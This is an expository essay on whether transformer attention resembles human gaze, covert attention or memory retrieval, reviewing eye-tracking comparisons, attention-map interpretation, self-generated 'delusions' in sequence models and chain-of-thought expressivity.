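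### Results from newer models

The ActiveVision scores predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the following months. Related tests show large improvements on some visual tasks and much smaller ones on others.

The clearest progress is on a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Models have to find any mistake using the official instructions, a tool for enlarging the image and the ability to run code. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, a Chinese news report from September 2026, puts GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at 80%. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of November 2025, had reached 28%. Since the models could choose what to enlarge, the test doesn't show how well they would do with a single encoding of each photograph.

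Counting remains difficult for models. On *PhysCount* (2026), which distinguishes the number of things that appear in an image from the number that physically exist, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 out of 100, while people averaged 97.1. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of subtle cues in pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%. According to the Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), an analysis of more than 8,500 wrong answers attributed 94% of them to missed visual information and 5% to faulty logic. Cropping the images hardly helped, which fits poorly with the results of Zhang and colleagues. However, a question about who holds unspoken authority in a room depends less on small text than a question about a sign does.

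More looking does not always help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on scientific images and gives them inspection tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. The number of tool calls doesn't measure how well each one was chosen, and in the eye-movement experiments, people differed from random searchers in how well they chose where to look.

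The architecture may not explain every failure. In older results from a test called BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on a task that involved tracing lines through intersections, while most other models scored zero, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The lines were simpler than ActiveVision's ropes and trails. Still, if one model can do the task, the others' failures may have more to do with training or image encoding than with anything common to all transformers.

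### A world that moves during the computation

An animal's surroundings can change while its brain is still processing the last fixation. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second. A transformer's context stays the same during the forward pass, so even a slow computation finishes before its input can change. Sampling doesn't require a changing world, but an observer in an unchanging one misses several things.

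Moving can give an observer information that a single image lacks. An object of width $W$ at distance $D$ takes up an angle of about $W/D$. A box 10 centimetres wide at one metre and a box one metre wide at ten metres both take up 0.1 radians, so they can look the same. If the observer moves 5 centimetres to the side, the near box shifts by 0.05 radians and the far one by 0.005, which distinguishes them. If the two boxes produce the same patches in the first image and nothing around them indicates their distance, no choice of attention weights over that image could tell them apart. *An Exam for Active Observers* points out that researchers have known this about several vision problems since the 1980s. For instance, working out an object's shape from its shading has no unique solution for a passive observer, but can have one for an observer that controls its sensors.

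Movement in the world can help in the same way. A moth that matches the bark of a tree becomes obvious when it crawls. A model can use this kind of information if its context includes a video, because the frames record the change. However, a query can't bring in frames from after the video ends.

A changing world also exposes mistakes. A fielder who misjudges a ball's path sees the error grow and can correct it before the ball lands. When a model misreads a sentence in a fixed context, no later event will contradict the mistake, because the text does not change.

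A model that controls a robot combines the two situations, because it works from snapshots of a world that may have changed since they were taken. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports on a test in which language models directed a simulated humanoid that moved for only a small fraction of each session. In a separate experiment by Robocurve, OpenAI's Astra model controlled real robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. New software let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in one response. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the arms succeeded in all ten attempts instead of five. The bottles stayed in place while the model computed its next command. If they had been rolling across the table, a series of commands based on one snapshot would probably have missed them.

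## What attention patterns resemble: gaze, covert attention or memory retrieval

Unlike a saccade, an attention query brings in no new input during a forward pass. The weights it produces could still be highest on the words or places that people look at. To test this, researchers record people's eye movements while they read or view pictures, give a transformer the same material, and correlate its attention weights with the gaze data. Covert attention and memory retrieval are also possible human counterparts of transformer attention, because both select from available information without bringing in anything new.

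### Reading times

*Eye Gaze and Self-attention* (Bensemann, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compared attention in 31 transformer variants with dwell time, the total time that readers' eyes rested on each word. The eye-tracking data came from six collections, with texts ranging from an Agatha Christie novel to short passages that readers checked for sarcasm. The models were all bidirectional, like Google's BERT, which encodes text instead of generating it and lets every token attend to every other. For each layer, Bensemann and colleagues averaged the attention that a word received from all the tokens in its sentence. They expressed both this attention and the word's dwell time as shares of the sentence's total, then calculated the rank correlation between them, which is 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

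The first layer gave the best match in 66.2% of cases. BERT's first layer reached a correlation of 0.82 on the novel and 0.71 on short passages of news and fiction. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

Pooling words from different sentences inflates these correlations. On average, a word receives 25% of both attention and dwell time in a four-word sentence, but 5% in a 20-word sentence. Two measures that are uncorrelated within every sentence would therefore still correlate across a whole text. Bensemann and colleagues removed one-word sentences because they inflated the results, but other short sentences have the same effect to a lesser degree. When they calculated each word's share of its paragraph instead of its sentence, many of the correlations became much weaker.

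The best match came from the first layer, where a token's vector contains only its identity and position. Attention there can depend on which words are present, but not on anything the network has computed about the sentence. Readers spend longer on long and rare words, and a network could give more attention to the same words without representing the sentence's meaning.

Twelve people read sentences while their dwell times were recorded. BERT's correlation with those times was 0.69 when the readers judged the sentiment of film reviews and 0.72 when they answered questions after reading. It fell to 0.32 when the question was on the screen while they read. The match was thus weakest in the condition most like active sampling, where readers could look for the answer. However, BERT received only the sentences, so part of the drop may have occurred because the readers had a question and the model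 did not.

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, used recordings of the same readers. Training BERT further on two of the readers' tasks did not bring its attention closer to their gaze. The study also compared transformers with the E-Z Reader, an established model of eye movements in reading that calculates fixation times from each word's predictability and assumptions about saccades.

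Brandl and colleagues measured attention in two ways. One was to average the weights in the last layer. The other, attention flow, treats the layers as a network of pipes in which each attention weight is the capacity of one pipe, and calculates how much could flow from each input word to the top. These are the correlations with gaze on 48 sentences that people read both normally and while looking for a particular kind of fact:

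| Predictor of gaze | Normal reading | Looking for a fact |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last-layer weights | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Rarity of each word | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Attention flow matched people's gaze well, but word frequency in English, which requires no neural network, did nearly as well. On film reviews, word frequency and the E-Z Reader model both matched gaze better than attention flow did. Attention flow also matched normal reading better than reading for a task, and Brandl and colleagues conclude that it does not reflect how a task changes people's gaze.

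More recent work covers models that generate text. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one. Attention in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral matched their gaze best in the middle and upper layers, whereas attention in BERT-type models again matched best in the first. Word length may explain some of the agreement, since it correlated with total reading time (0.43). *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), a review, also finds that results vary with the layer and the method of comparison, and a match somewhere is less surprising when there are so many combinations to try.

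The mask in a text generator also distorts how much attention each word receives. If every word in a ten-word text spreads its attention evenly over itself and the earlier words, the first word receives 29 times as much attention as the last, only because more words can attend to it. Bensemann and colleagues left text generators out of their study because early tokens cannot attend to later ones.

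A match with reading times doesn't require attention. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports one for Mamba, a type of network that has no attention heads and carries a running summary of the text from word to word. For each word, Mamba calculates a timestep, a number that affects how strongly the word changes the summary.

### Games, films and photographs

In *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game* (Lin, Li and Yang, 2024), two monkeys played a version of Pac-Man. The researchers trained a transformer with two layers of two attention heads each to predict which way a monkey would turn at each junction, and it was right 87.7% of the time. They never trained it on eye movements, yet the parts of the maze that received the most attention were, on average, the closest to where the monkey was looking. Ten people also marked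 the tiles they thought most relevant to the monkey's decision, but their choices predicted its gaze less well than the transformer's attention did.

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, compared 36 vision transformers with 104 people who watched short clips from films and television. Half of the networks learned from labelled photographs and half learned without labels by DINO, a method that trains a network to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture. The researchers treated the point where each head's attention peaked in a frame as its "gaze". Among the networks' five best heads, only those of the 12-layer DINO networks were about as close to typical human gaze as individual adults were. Networks with the same architecture that had learned from labels were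 much further away, so the likeness depends on training and attention alone does not produce it.

The match with human gaze also depends on the choice of heads. In the layers with the best match, only 24 of 144 heads concentrated on faces, as people tend to. Another 92 covered whole bodies, and 28 attended mostly to the background. Attention in the face heads peaked on a face about 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults' gaze. In a second collection of films, the match held for dramas with human actors but was much poorer for nature films.

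In one clip of two boys talking to each other, adults switched their gaze between them four times, almost in unison, while the face heads stayed mainly on the boy whose face looked larger. The networks received each frame separately, so they had no information about how the boys' mouths and heads moved.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, found a weakness in rank correlation, the usual measure of agreement. It ignores how large the differences between parts of an image are, so an almost even spread of attention can score higher than a map with a clear focus. They trained four image-captioning models and compared their attention with the gaze of 49 people who described the same 200 photographs. Two models wrote captions with a transformer and two with an LSTM, an older type of network that here used soft attention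 to read the image. The LSTM models scored 81–89% of the agreement between one person and another, and the transformers 47–74%, even with the best of their 32 heads. But the LSTM models spread their attention over the equivalent of 195 of the image's 196 patches, while people's gaze covered about 18 or 26, depending on the task. Qwen3.5 9B, a much larger model released in 2026, scored about the same as the best of the four small models.

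Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, to point to where they would look in 4,887 scenes, with instructions either to search for an object or to remember the scene. When the object was present, Qwen's search points correlated at 0.73 with the fixations of people searching for it and at 0.15 with those of people memorising the scene. When the object was absent, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.19, which suggests that the model had learned where such objects usually are. This resembles Yarbus's finding that a task changes where people look.

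However, the models gave these points as written answers. Maps that Zhang made from the attention weights also changed with the task, but they matched human fixations less well, even though Zhang had picked the layers that worked best on pilot images. When the models ranked places to search in scenes without the object, their order matched the order of human fixations barely better than chance. Qwen often concluded that the object was absent before listing places where it might have been, whereas a person who already knew it was absent would have no reason to search.

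### Why a match does not show sampling

Gaze and attention weights can match because both depend on the content of a scene. In the Pac-Man study, one head in the first layer concentrated on Pac-Man and the other gave more weight to objects worth more juice. A monkey deciding where to turn also has good reason to look at Pac-Man and those objects. But the monkey had to look at them to see them in detail, while the network received the contents of every tile before it calculated any weights.

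Gaze totals also leave out how looks depend on earlier ones. If someone checks a drawer because the table was empty, a heat map records the table and the drawer but not the reason for the move. Evidence of active sampling would have to come from the order of fixations or from how they change as information arrives. Transformer attention matched gaze poorly in these respects when people searched a scene, followed a conversation between two boys or read with a question on the screen. Each failure may have a more specific cause, such as the lack of motion in the film frames. The studies still give good evidence that transformers and people often favour the same things, but very little that they do so by a similar process.

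### Why a map of attention is not a record of looks

From the second layer upwards, each position holds a mixture of information from several tokens, which is how a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 could retrieve information about Zambia at the position of the word "a".

Suppose token C puts 90% of its attention weight on B and 10% on A. In the layer below, B had put 70% of its weight on A and the rest on itself. If we ignore what tokens carry forward unchanged, A's share of what C receives is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.73$, or 73%, although an attention map of the upper layer shows only 10%.

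Attention rollout, the method that Lin and colleagues used, corrects for this by multiplying the layers together. It assumes that half of each token's new vector comes from attention and half from its old vector. For two layers with attention matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, the result is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}I\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(A_2A_1 + A_2 + A_1 + I\right)$$

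where $I$, the identity matrix, stands for the old vector. The product $A_2A_1$ covers information that travelled through another token on the way. It was tiny in the Pac-Man network, so a plain sum of the two layers gave nearly the same map. Indirect routes matter more in deeper networks, which may be why BERT's last-layer weights barely correlated with gaze while its attention flow correlated well.

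Another obstacle is that much of the attention weight goes to tokens with little content. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that language models put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks. When they removed the sinks from the cache to save memory, the models' predictions became much worse, but keeping just the first four tokens prevented this. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well, so the original words hardly mattered.

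When no token matches, a head must still assign its weight somewhere, and the first token is available to every later one. The first token's value vector is usually small, so weight placed there adds little to the result. If 90% of the weight falls on a value of 0 and 10% on a value of 10, the output is 1, all of it from the second token. By contrast, a person who spent 90% of the time looking at the first word of a page would not be reading the rest. Researchers who compare attention with gaze therefore edit the attention maps first. Zhang set two corners of each image map to zero because they received high weights whatever the picture showed, and Brandl and colleagues left out the first and last tokens of each sentence.

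Even an edited map may not show what affected the model's answer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested text classifiers that processed the words with a recurrent network and then combined them with a single attention step. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace could also often replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction, so neither set of weights seems to explain it.

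Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a trained network's attention weights depend on its other parameters, so swapping in new weights for one example at a time does not show that a working model could have learned them. Training whole models to give similar predictions with different attention was harder than swapping weights for single examples. They also fixed the attention weights in a simpler model that could not take the surrounding words into account, and the originally learned weights helped it more than the alternatives did. They concluded that attention can offer one plausible explanation without being the only one. For some of the tasks, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

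The reply supports using attention weights as evidence about a model, but not as a complete record of what the model used. A test by Brandl and colleagues suggests the same for transformers. They gave BERT the words of a sentence in order of importance and measured how quickly it reached the right answer. When the task was to find a fact, ordering the words by human gaze worked better than ordering them by attention flow, a summary of attention, so gaze was the better guide to the words BERT needed.

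### Covert attention

The main objection to the gaze comparison doesn't apply to covert attention, which selects among signals that have already arrived. In experiments that Michael Posner described in 1980, people kept their eyes on the centre of a screen and pressed a key when a light appeared to one side. An arrow shown beforehand pointed to the correct side about 80% of the time. People responded faster than usual when the arrow was right and more slowly than usual when it was wrong. The light was the same in both cases, so the cue had changed how the brain processed it. Transformer attention weights add up to one, so they would also produce a gain in one place and a loss in another.

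The likeness depends partly on what covert attention is. According to the premotor theory, which Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed in 1987, a covert shift is an eye movement that the brain prepares but does not carry out. They found an extra delay when people had to redirect attention across the middle of the visual field, as expected if the brain had to cancel one movement and plan another in the opposite direction. Later, Tirin Moore and colleagues stimulated monkeys' frontal eye fields, which help control saccades, too weakly to move the eyes. The monkeys became better at detecting changes where stronger stimulation would have sent their gaze.

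This is strong evidence that covert attention and eye movement control share machinery, but the theory claims they are the same. Other recordings from the frontal eye fields count against that claim, because the neurons most closely linked to triggering saccades stay quiet during covert shifts. If the theory were right, covert attention would depend on having eyes to move, and a transformer could at most loosely imitate it. A system without eyes could have something closer if covert attention is a separate way of weighting signals.

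Morgan, Albanna and Herman (2025), in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention*, tested how closely a transformer could resemble primate visual attention. Their model received seven images in sequence on each trial. The second contained a cue, the third was blank, and the fourth showed four striped patches. In half of the trials, one patch tilted in the sixth image. The cue indicated how likely a tilt was in a given place. The model earned a reward for correctly reporting a tilt, or for waiting if there was none.

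After the most reliable cue, the model detected a 10-degree tilt in about 50% of trials when it occurred in the cued place and about 15% when it occurred elsewhere. When the cue carried no information, the difference almost disappeared. The model's attention stayed on the cued place during the blank image, evened out when the patches appeared, and returned to the cued place just before a tilt was due. Forcing attention to a place when the tilt occurred changed what the model detected, but forcing it during the cue had little effect. Stimulating the brains of monkeys gives similar results.

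These effects came from transformer attention combined with a memory that Morgan and colleagues had added. The memory kept a summary for each quarter of the image and used it to adjust attention. In a version closer to an ordinary transformer, the memory's contents joined the image patches as extra tokens, and the effect of the cue was weak. Versions trained on correct answers instead of rewards performed the task reasonably well but did not use the cue. The study shows that a small network built around attention can reproduce Posner's effect, but it gives no reason to expect the effect in large models not designed to produce it.

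Brain recordings give little extra support. Christian and colleagues used their models' attention maps to predict the brain activity of eight people who kept their eyes on the centre of each picture. They expected the best predictions in the parietal cortex, which helps determine which places deserve attention, but predictions were worst there among the four areas tested. However, the viewers had to say whether they had seen a picture before, while the models wrote captions, so different parts of the picture may have mattered for each task.

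A deeper problem with the analogy for text generators is that a transformer computes and stores a key and a value for every token, however little attention the token receives. People attending to one thing often retain little of the rest, like the viewers who missed the gorilla while counting passes. But if a contract names a guarantor on the first page and no head gives the name much weight for the next forty pages, a transformer can still retrieve the name in full to answer a question at the end.

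### Memory retrieval

In some experiments with people, the query also arrives after the material. In 1960 George Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. People could usually name only four or five letters. In other trials, a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, and people could then name about three of its four letters. They did not know in advance which row it would be, so about nine letters must have been available to them when the tone sounded. The advantage was gone within about a second.

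Later studies found that people can also select from a more lasting memory. A cue that arrives a second or more after a display disappears still improves their memory of the item it points to. Neither this cue nor the tone in Sperling's experiment contains information about the items themselves. Sperling's tone acts like a query, the position of a row like a key, and the letters like values. The main difference is that people's memory of the letters fades, unlike the entries in a transformer's cache.

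Eye movements sometimes accompany this kind of retrieval. In 2000 Daniel Richardson and Michael Spivey had people listen to facts while watching one of four parts of a screen. When later asked about a fact, people tended to look at the part they had been watching when they heard it, although it was now empty. They were no more accurate when they did so. In later experiments by Roger Johansson and Mikael Johansson, people remembered objects better when they had to look at where the objects had been than when they had to look elsewhere. The viewer can't get information about a missing object from an empty part of a screen, so such a look fails the fourth condition for active sampling. It seems to help by cueing memory, and in that respect it resembles an attention query more than an ordinary saccade does.

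Cue-based theories of reading offer an even closer parallel. To understand a verb, a reader has to find its subject, which may be several words back. In these theories, the verb provides cues, such as "subject" and "plural", that retrieve the stored word that matches best. In "The key to the cabinets was rusty", the cues from "was" are "subject" and "singular", and "key" matches both. If each match adds 2 to a word's score, "key" scores 4 and "cabinets" scores 0, and a softmax gives "key" 98% of the weight. In the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets were rusty", "key" matches only "subject" and "cabinets" only "plural", so each gets 50%. Readers make this kind of mistake too, and they are less troubled by "were" when a plural noun comes before it.

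The best-known theory of this kind, which Richard Lewis and Shravan Vasishth published in 2005, gives each stored word a level of activation that depends partly on how well it matches the cues. Random noise also affects retrieval, and the chance of retrieving a given word is approximately a softmax of the activation levels. However, the reader retrieves one word at a time, as in hard attention, while a transformer head returns a blend. In 2021 Soo Hyun Ryu and Lewis looked for the same interference in GPT-2, an early language model trained only to predict the next word. Its attention was more spread out when a sentence contained similar nouns that could be mistaken for each other, as the theory predicts for people.

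In *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), Samuel Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie go further and propose that human memory also keeps keys separate from values. They argue that finding a memory and storing it have different requirements. Keys should differ as much as possible, so that a cue matches the right one, while values should preserve the content faithfully, even when two memories are alike. Someone who parks in the same garage every day has many almost identical memories, and needs something other than their content to find today's. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus holds the keys and the neocortex the values.

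On this account, much forgetting is a failure to find memories that still exist. Experiments on mice show that this can happen. After a drug had apparently erased a fear memory, researchers brought the fear back by using light to activate neurons that had been active during learning. That result also fits theories that do not separate keys from values, so the division between the two brain areas remains a hypothesis.

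The models that changed where they pointed when their task changed have no separate component that directs attention. The task is part of the context and influences the result as any other text does. Based on this, Zhang suggests that people's control over their attention may also come from learning and from retrieving what suits the context.

### How the three counterparts compare

| | Saccade | Covert attention | Memory retrieval | Query in a text generator |
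|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings in new sensory detail | Yes | No | No | No |
| Works after the material has gone from view | No | Only briefly | Yes | Yes |
| What happens to things not selected | They stay in the scene | People often lose them | They may fade | They stay in the cache |
| Changes what is stored | Adds to it | Affects what enters | Often | No |

Memory retrieval is the best match for a text generator. It explains how a query can find something from much earlier in the text, and why the query doesn't affect what the context contains. But recalling something usually makes it easier to recall again and can distort it, while reading a cache entry leaves it unchanged. People also retrieve one or a few things at a time, whereas a large model computes thousands of attention weightings for each token. Many of these have little to do with remembering, such as those of a previous-token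 head, which only copies information from the token before.

Covert attention is a better comparison for an image encoder, because attention there affects how the network processes the image, not just what it reads from a finished store. However, this attention doesn't require a cue or task, and patches that receive little weight are still present in the next layer. Gaze is the weakest comparison in both cases. It fits well only when a system uses its attention to choose something it must then fetch, such as an enlarged crop of a photograph.

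If engineers design the software to discard cache entries that have received little attention, a name mentioned early on may be gone by the time it is needed to answer a question. In this respect, such a system is closer to covert attention than one that keeps every entry.

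## Whether a model's own words can supply the missing response

The argument against attention as active sampling applies only to a single forward pass. A defender of the comparison can reply that the context changes between passes. Attention helps determine each new token, which later queries can attend to. It is therefore part of a loop in which output becomes input, much as each saccade brings in detail that influences the next one.

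This loop meets two of the conditions for active sampling, because there are many possible tokens and the choice determines which one arrives. Whether it is a sampling loop depends on the fourth condition, that the observer could not have computed the observation from information it already had.

Let $D$ be the context, $w$ the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and $u$ the random number that the software uses to pick a token from the model's probabilities. Together, these determine the token $x$:

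$$x = f(D, w, u)$$

Now let $S$ be a fact about the world, such as whether today's train is late. The random number has no connection with the train, so an observer that already has $D$ and $w$ learns nothing about the train from $x$:

$$H(S \mid D, w) - H(S \mid D, w, x) = 0$$

The next token depends on $D$, $w$, $x$ and a fresh random number, so the same reasoning applies to it and to any amount of text the model generates. The random draw makes each token partly unpredictable, but this unpredictability is just noise, like static on a screen.

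The result holds only for an observer that has the weights. A person without them can learn the capital of Mongolia by asking the model. The result also assumes that only the model adds to the context, since text from a user or a tool can depend on the train.

### A coin under a cup

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a cup before anyone sees it. Lifting the cup removes one bit of uncertainty. A model that writes "The coin shows heads" while the coin is still covered learns nothing about it, because it would have been just as likely to write this if the coin had shown tails.

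The model can still go wrong by treating its own sentence as a report. People who write that a coin shows heads have usually looked at it. If such reports are right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads after reading one as

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

This is correct for someone else's report. For the model's own guess, the 0.9 and the 0.1 should be replaced by two equal values, because the coin had no influence on the sentence, and the probability then stays at 0.5. Using 0.9 and 0.1 anyway looks like learning, because the uncertainty seems to fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. If the model writes the sentence again and counts it as a second, independent report, its probability rises to 0.988, but its guess still has only an even chance of being right.

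### Delusions in sequence models

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed the general form of this mistake and called it a delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that one. A model learns from records of these choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

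When the model only predicts what the expert will do and find, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 before the expert chooses. Once the expert opens box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there. But when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random, treats that choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. The model already predicts the records as well as possible, so a better fit to them would not help.

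The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, $do(a)$ means that something set the action to $a$ from outside, so the action says nothing about its usual causes. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $o$ is what the model observes after acting, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

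$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, the evidence from the choice itself. The model's belief then stays at 1/2 until it observes what is in the box, so it learns only from the effects of its action.

A longer example shows that the delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. A gambling machine has five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls an arm and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other one, to a third (0.25/0.75). But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together, these changes double the odds, so each loss makes the model more confident that the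 arm it pulled is the best.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each way of updating. In two of the three deluded runs, the agent settled on a wrong arm, and in one of these it chose the same arm 19 times although that arm paid out only five times. In all three runs where the agent treated its choices as interventions, it ended up choosing mostly the best arm.

The tokens a language model writes are actions and the tokens a user writes are observations, so the same word should have different effects depending on who wrote it. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that would teach this. The model predicts what an expert would do and then acts. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals the ideal action, and training raises the probability the model gives it. The method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Recorded text is not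 enough, because it doesn't show how the expert would have continued after the model's choice.

The delusion does not arise when the context already establishes the hidden fact. For example, if the prompt states where the prize is, the model's choice adds no false evidence. The danger is greatest when the context is ambiguous and the model cannot check the fact.

### Tests of the delusion

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, produced the delusion in a small transformer. It learned to open a padlock with 15 switches from the games of experts who knew the code. The code for the first ten switches was the same in every game, while the code for the last five was random. An expert who flipped one of those five was always right, so the model learned to predict success after such a flip, even when the flip was its own guess. Douglas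 and colleagues measured the gap between the model's predictions of success and the actual outcomes as 1.39, where 0 is perfect. After further training on its own games, with failures labelled as such, the gap fell to 0.18. Its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mainly become better at recognising its failures.

They also describe how a language model might make the same mistake. When asked about a paper whose author it is unsure of, the model guesses "Maxwell". On the next pass, its input text names Maxwell as the author, and the model elaborates on the error.

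*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London, reports an experiment close to the coin example. The researchers asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and then asked again. In some trials the conversation still showed its first answer, and in others the letters "xx" replaced it. When the model received no advice between the two questions, an ideal observer would have kept the same confidence whether the first answer was visible or hidden. The model's confidence exceeded the ideal by only 0.001 on average when the answer was hidden, but by 0.210 when it was visible. With the answer visible, the model never changed its answer.

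In a simpler task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model rejected it about three-quarters of the time. A visible answer adds unwarranted confidence, but the model can still reject it when the question is easy.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times, with all its earlier answers in the context. They checked whether its probabilities for the next answer stayed the same on average, as a coherent reasoner's should. The averages drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Passing this test would not rule out a delusion. A model whose belief moves to 0.9 after writing "heads" and to 0.1 after writing "tails" still averages 0.5, even though its belief is wrong every time.

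A model's earlier errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total, adding a number from a list in the prompt at each turn. The more mistakes the researchers planted in the earlier turns, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models had the same problem. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled record with more errors. Models trained to reason in writing before they answer were not affected.

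Written reasoning has a related weakness, though. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that models tend to strengthen their initial opinion as they reason. If they were responding to new evidence, nobody could predict from their initial opinion which way it would change.

### What a model gains by writing

A model still has to work out what follows from the information it has, and writing helps it do so.

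Suppose the coin is under one of five cups, and the prompt gives its starting position and then lists a hundred swaps, such as "second and fourth". The final position follows from the prompt, so a model gains no information by working it out. But working it out takes many steps, because the effect of each swap depends on where the coin was before that swap. A model that writes down the coin's position after every swap has to do only one small step at a time.

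Writing text helps a model because results move only upwards through the layers during a forward pass. A token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can build on it. A model with 126 layers, such as Llama-3.1-405B, can apply at most 126 layers in sequence in one pass, but up to 12,600 over a hundred passes. Each token carries little information between passes, less than 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000.

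Computer scientists, who call the written steps a chain of thought, have measured this benefit by asking which problems a transformer could solve in principle. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a circuit of fixed depth, in which signals pass through only a set number of logic gates however long the input is. Such circuits define a class of problems known as TC⁰, and transformers that answer without written steps cannot solve problems outside it.

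How far written steps extend this range depends on their number:

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most problems in L, a class close to TC⁰ |
| In proportion to $n$ | All regular languages, which include the problem of tracking five cups |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is some power of $n$ |

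The middle rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result for P. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets a transformer solve more problems.

These results show what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, but not whether training will find that setting. They also describe ever longer inputs, so we can learn little from them about a model of realistic size. For example, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a proof that a transformer with $L$ layers can't follow a chain of $L$ lookups in one pass if the product of its number of heads, their size and their numerical precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. For one layer and a prompt of a million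 tokens, that limit is about 2.4, which any practical model exceeds many times over.

Small-scale experiments support the theory. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers learned problems of the same kind as tracking the cups. They were always right when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased the steps. The paper also proves that text without relevant content, such as filler, can't replace the steps in such problems. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute but doesn't carry a result back to the bottom layer.

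### Facts from the weights

Writing can also help a model recall facts it learned in training but fails to produce when it answers immediately. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that mostly asked for a single fact and required no chain of reasoning. Written reasoning still helped, and the paper identified two causes.

Reasoning helps partly by giving the model extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of one set of questions correctly without reasoning, and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On another set, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. This doesn't conflict with the proof about filler, since recalling a single fact needs little step-by-step work. Adding more filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens on the first set, and then made the results worse.

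The other cause is that related facts prime the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning and removed any that gave away its answer. When they added the rest to the prompt and turned reasoning off, they recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer, as the Maxwell example would suggest.

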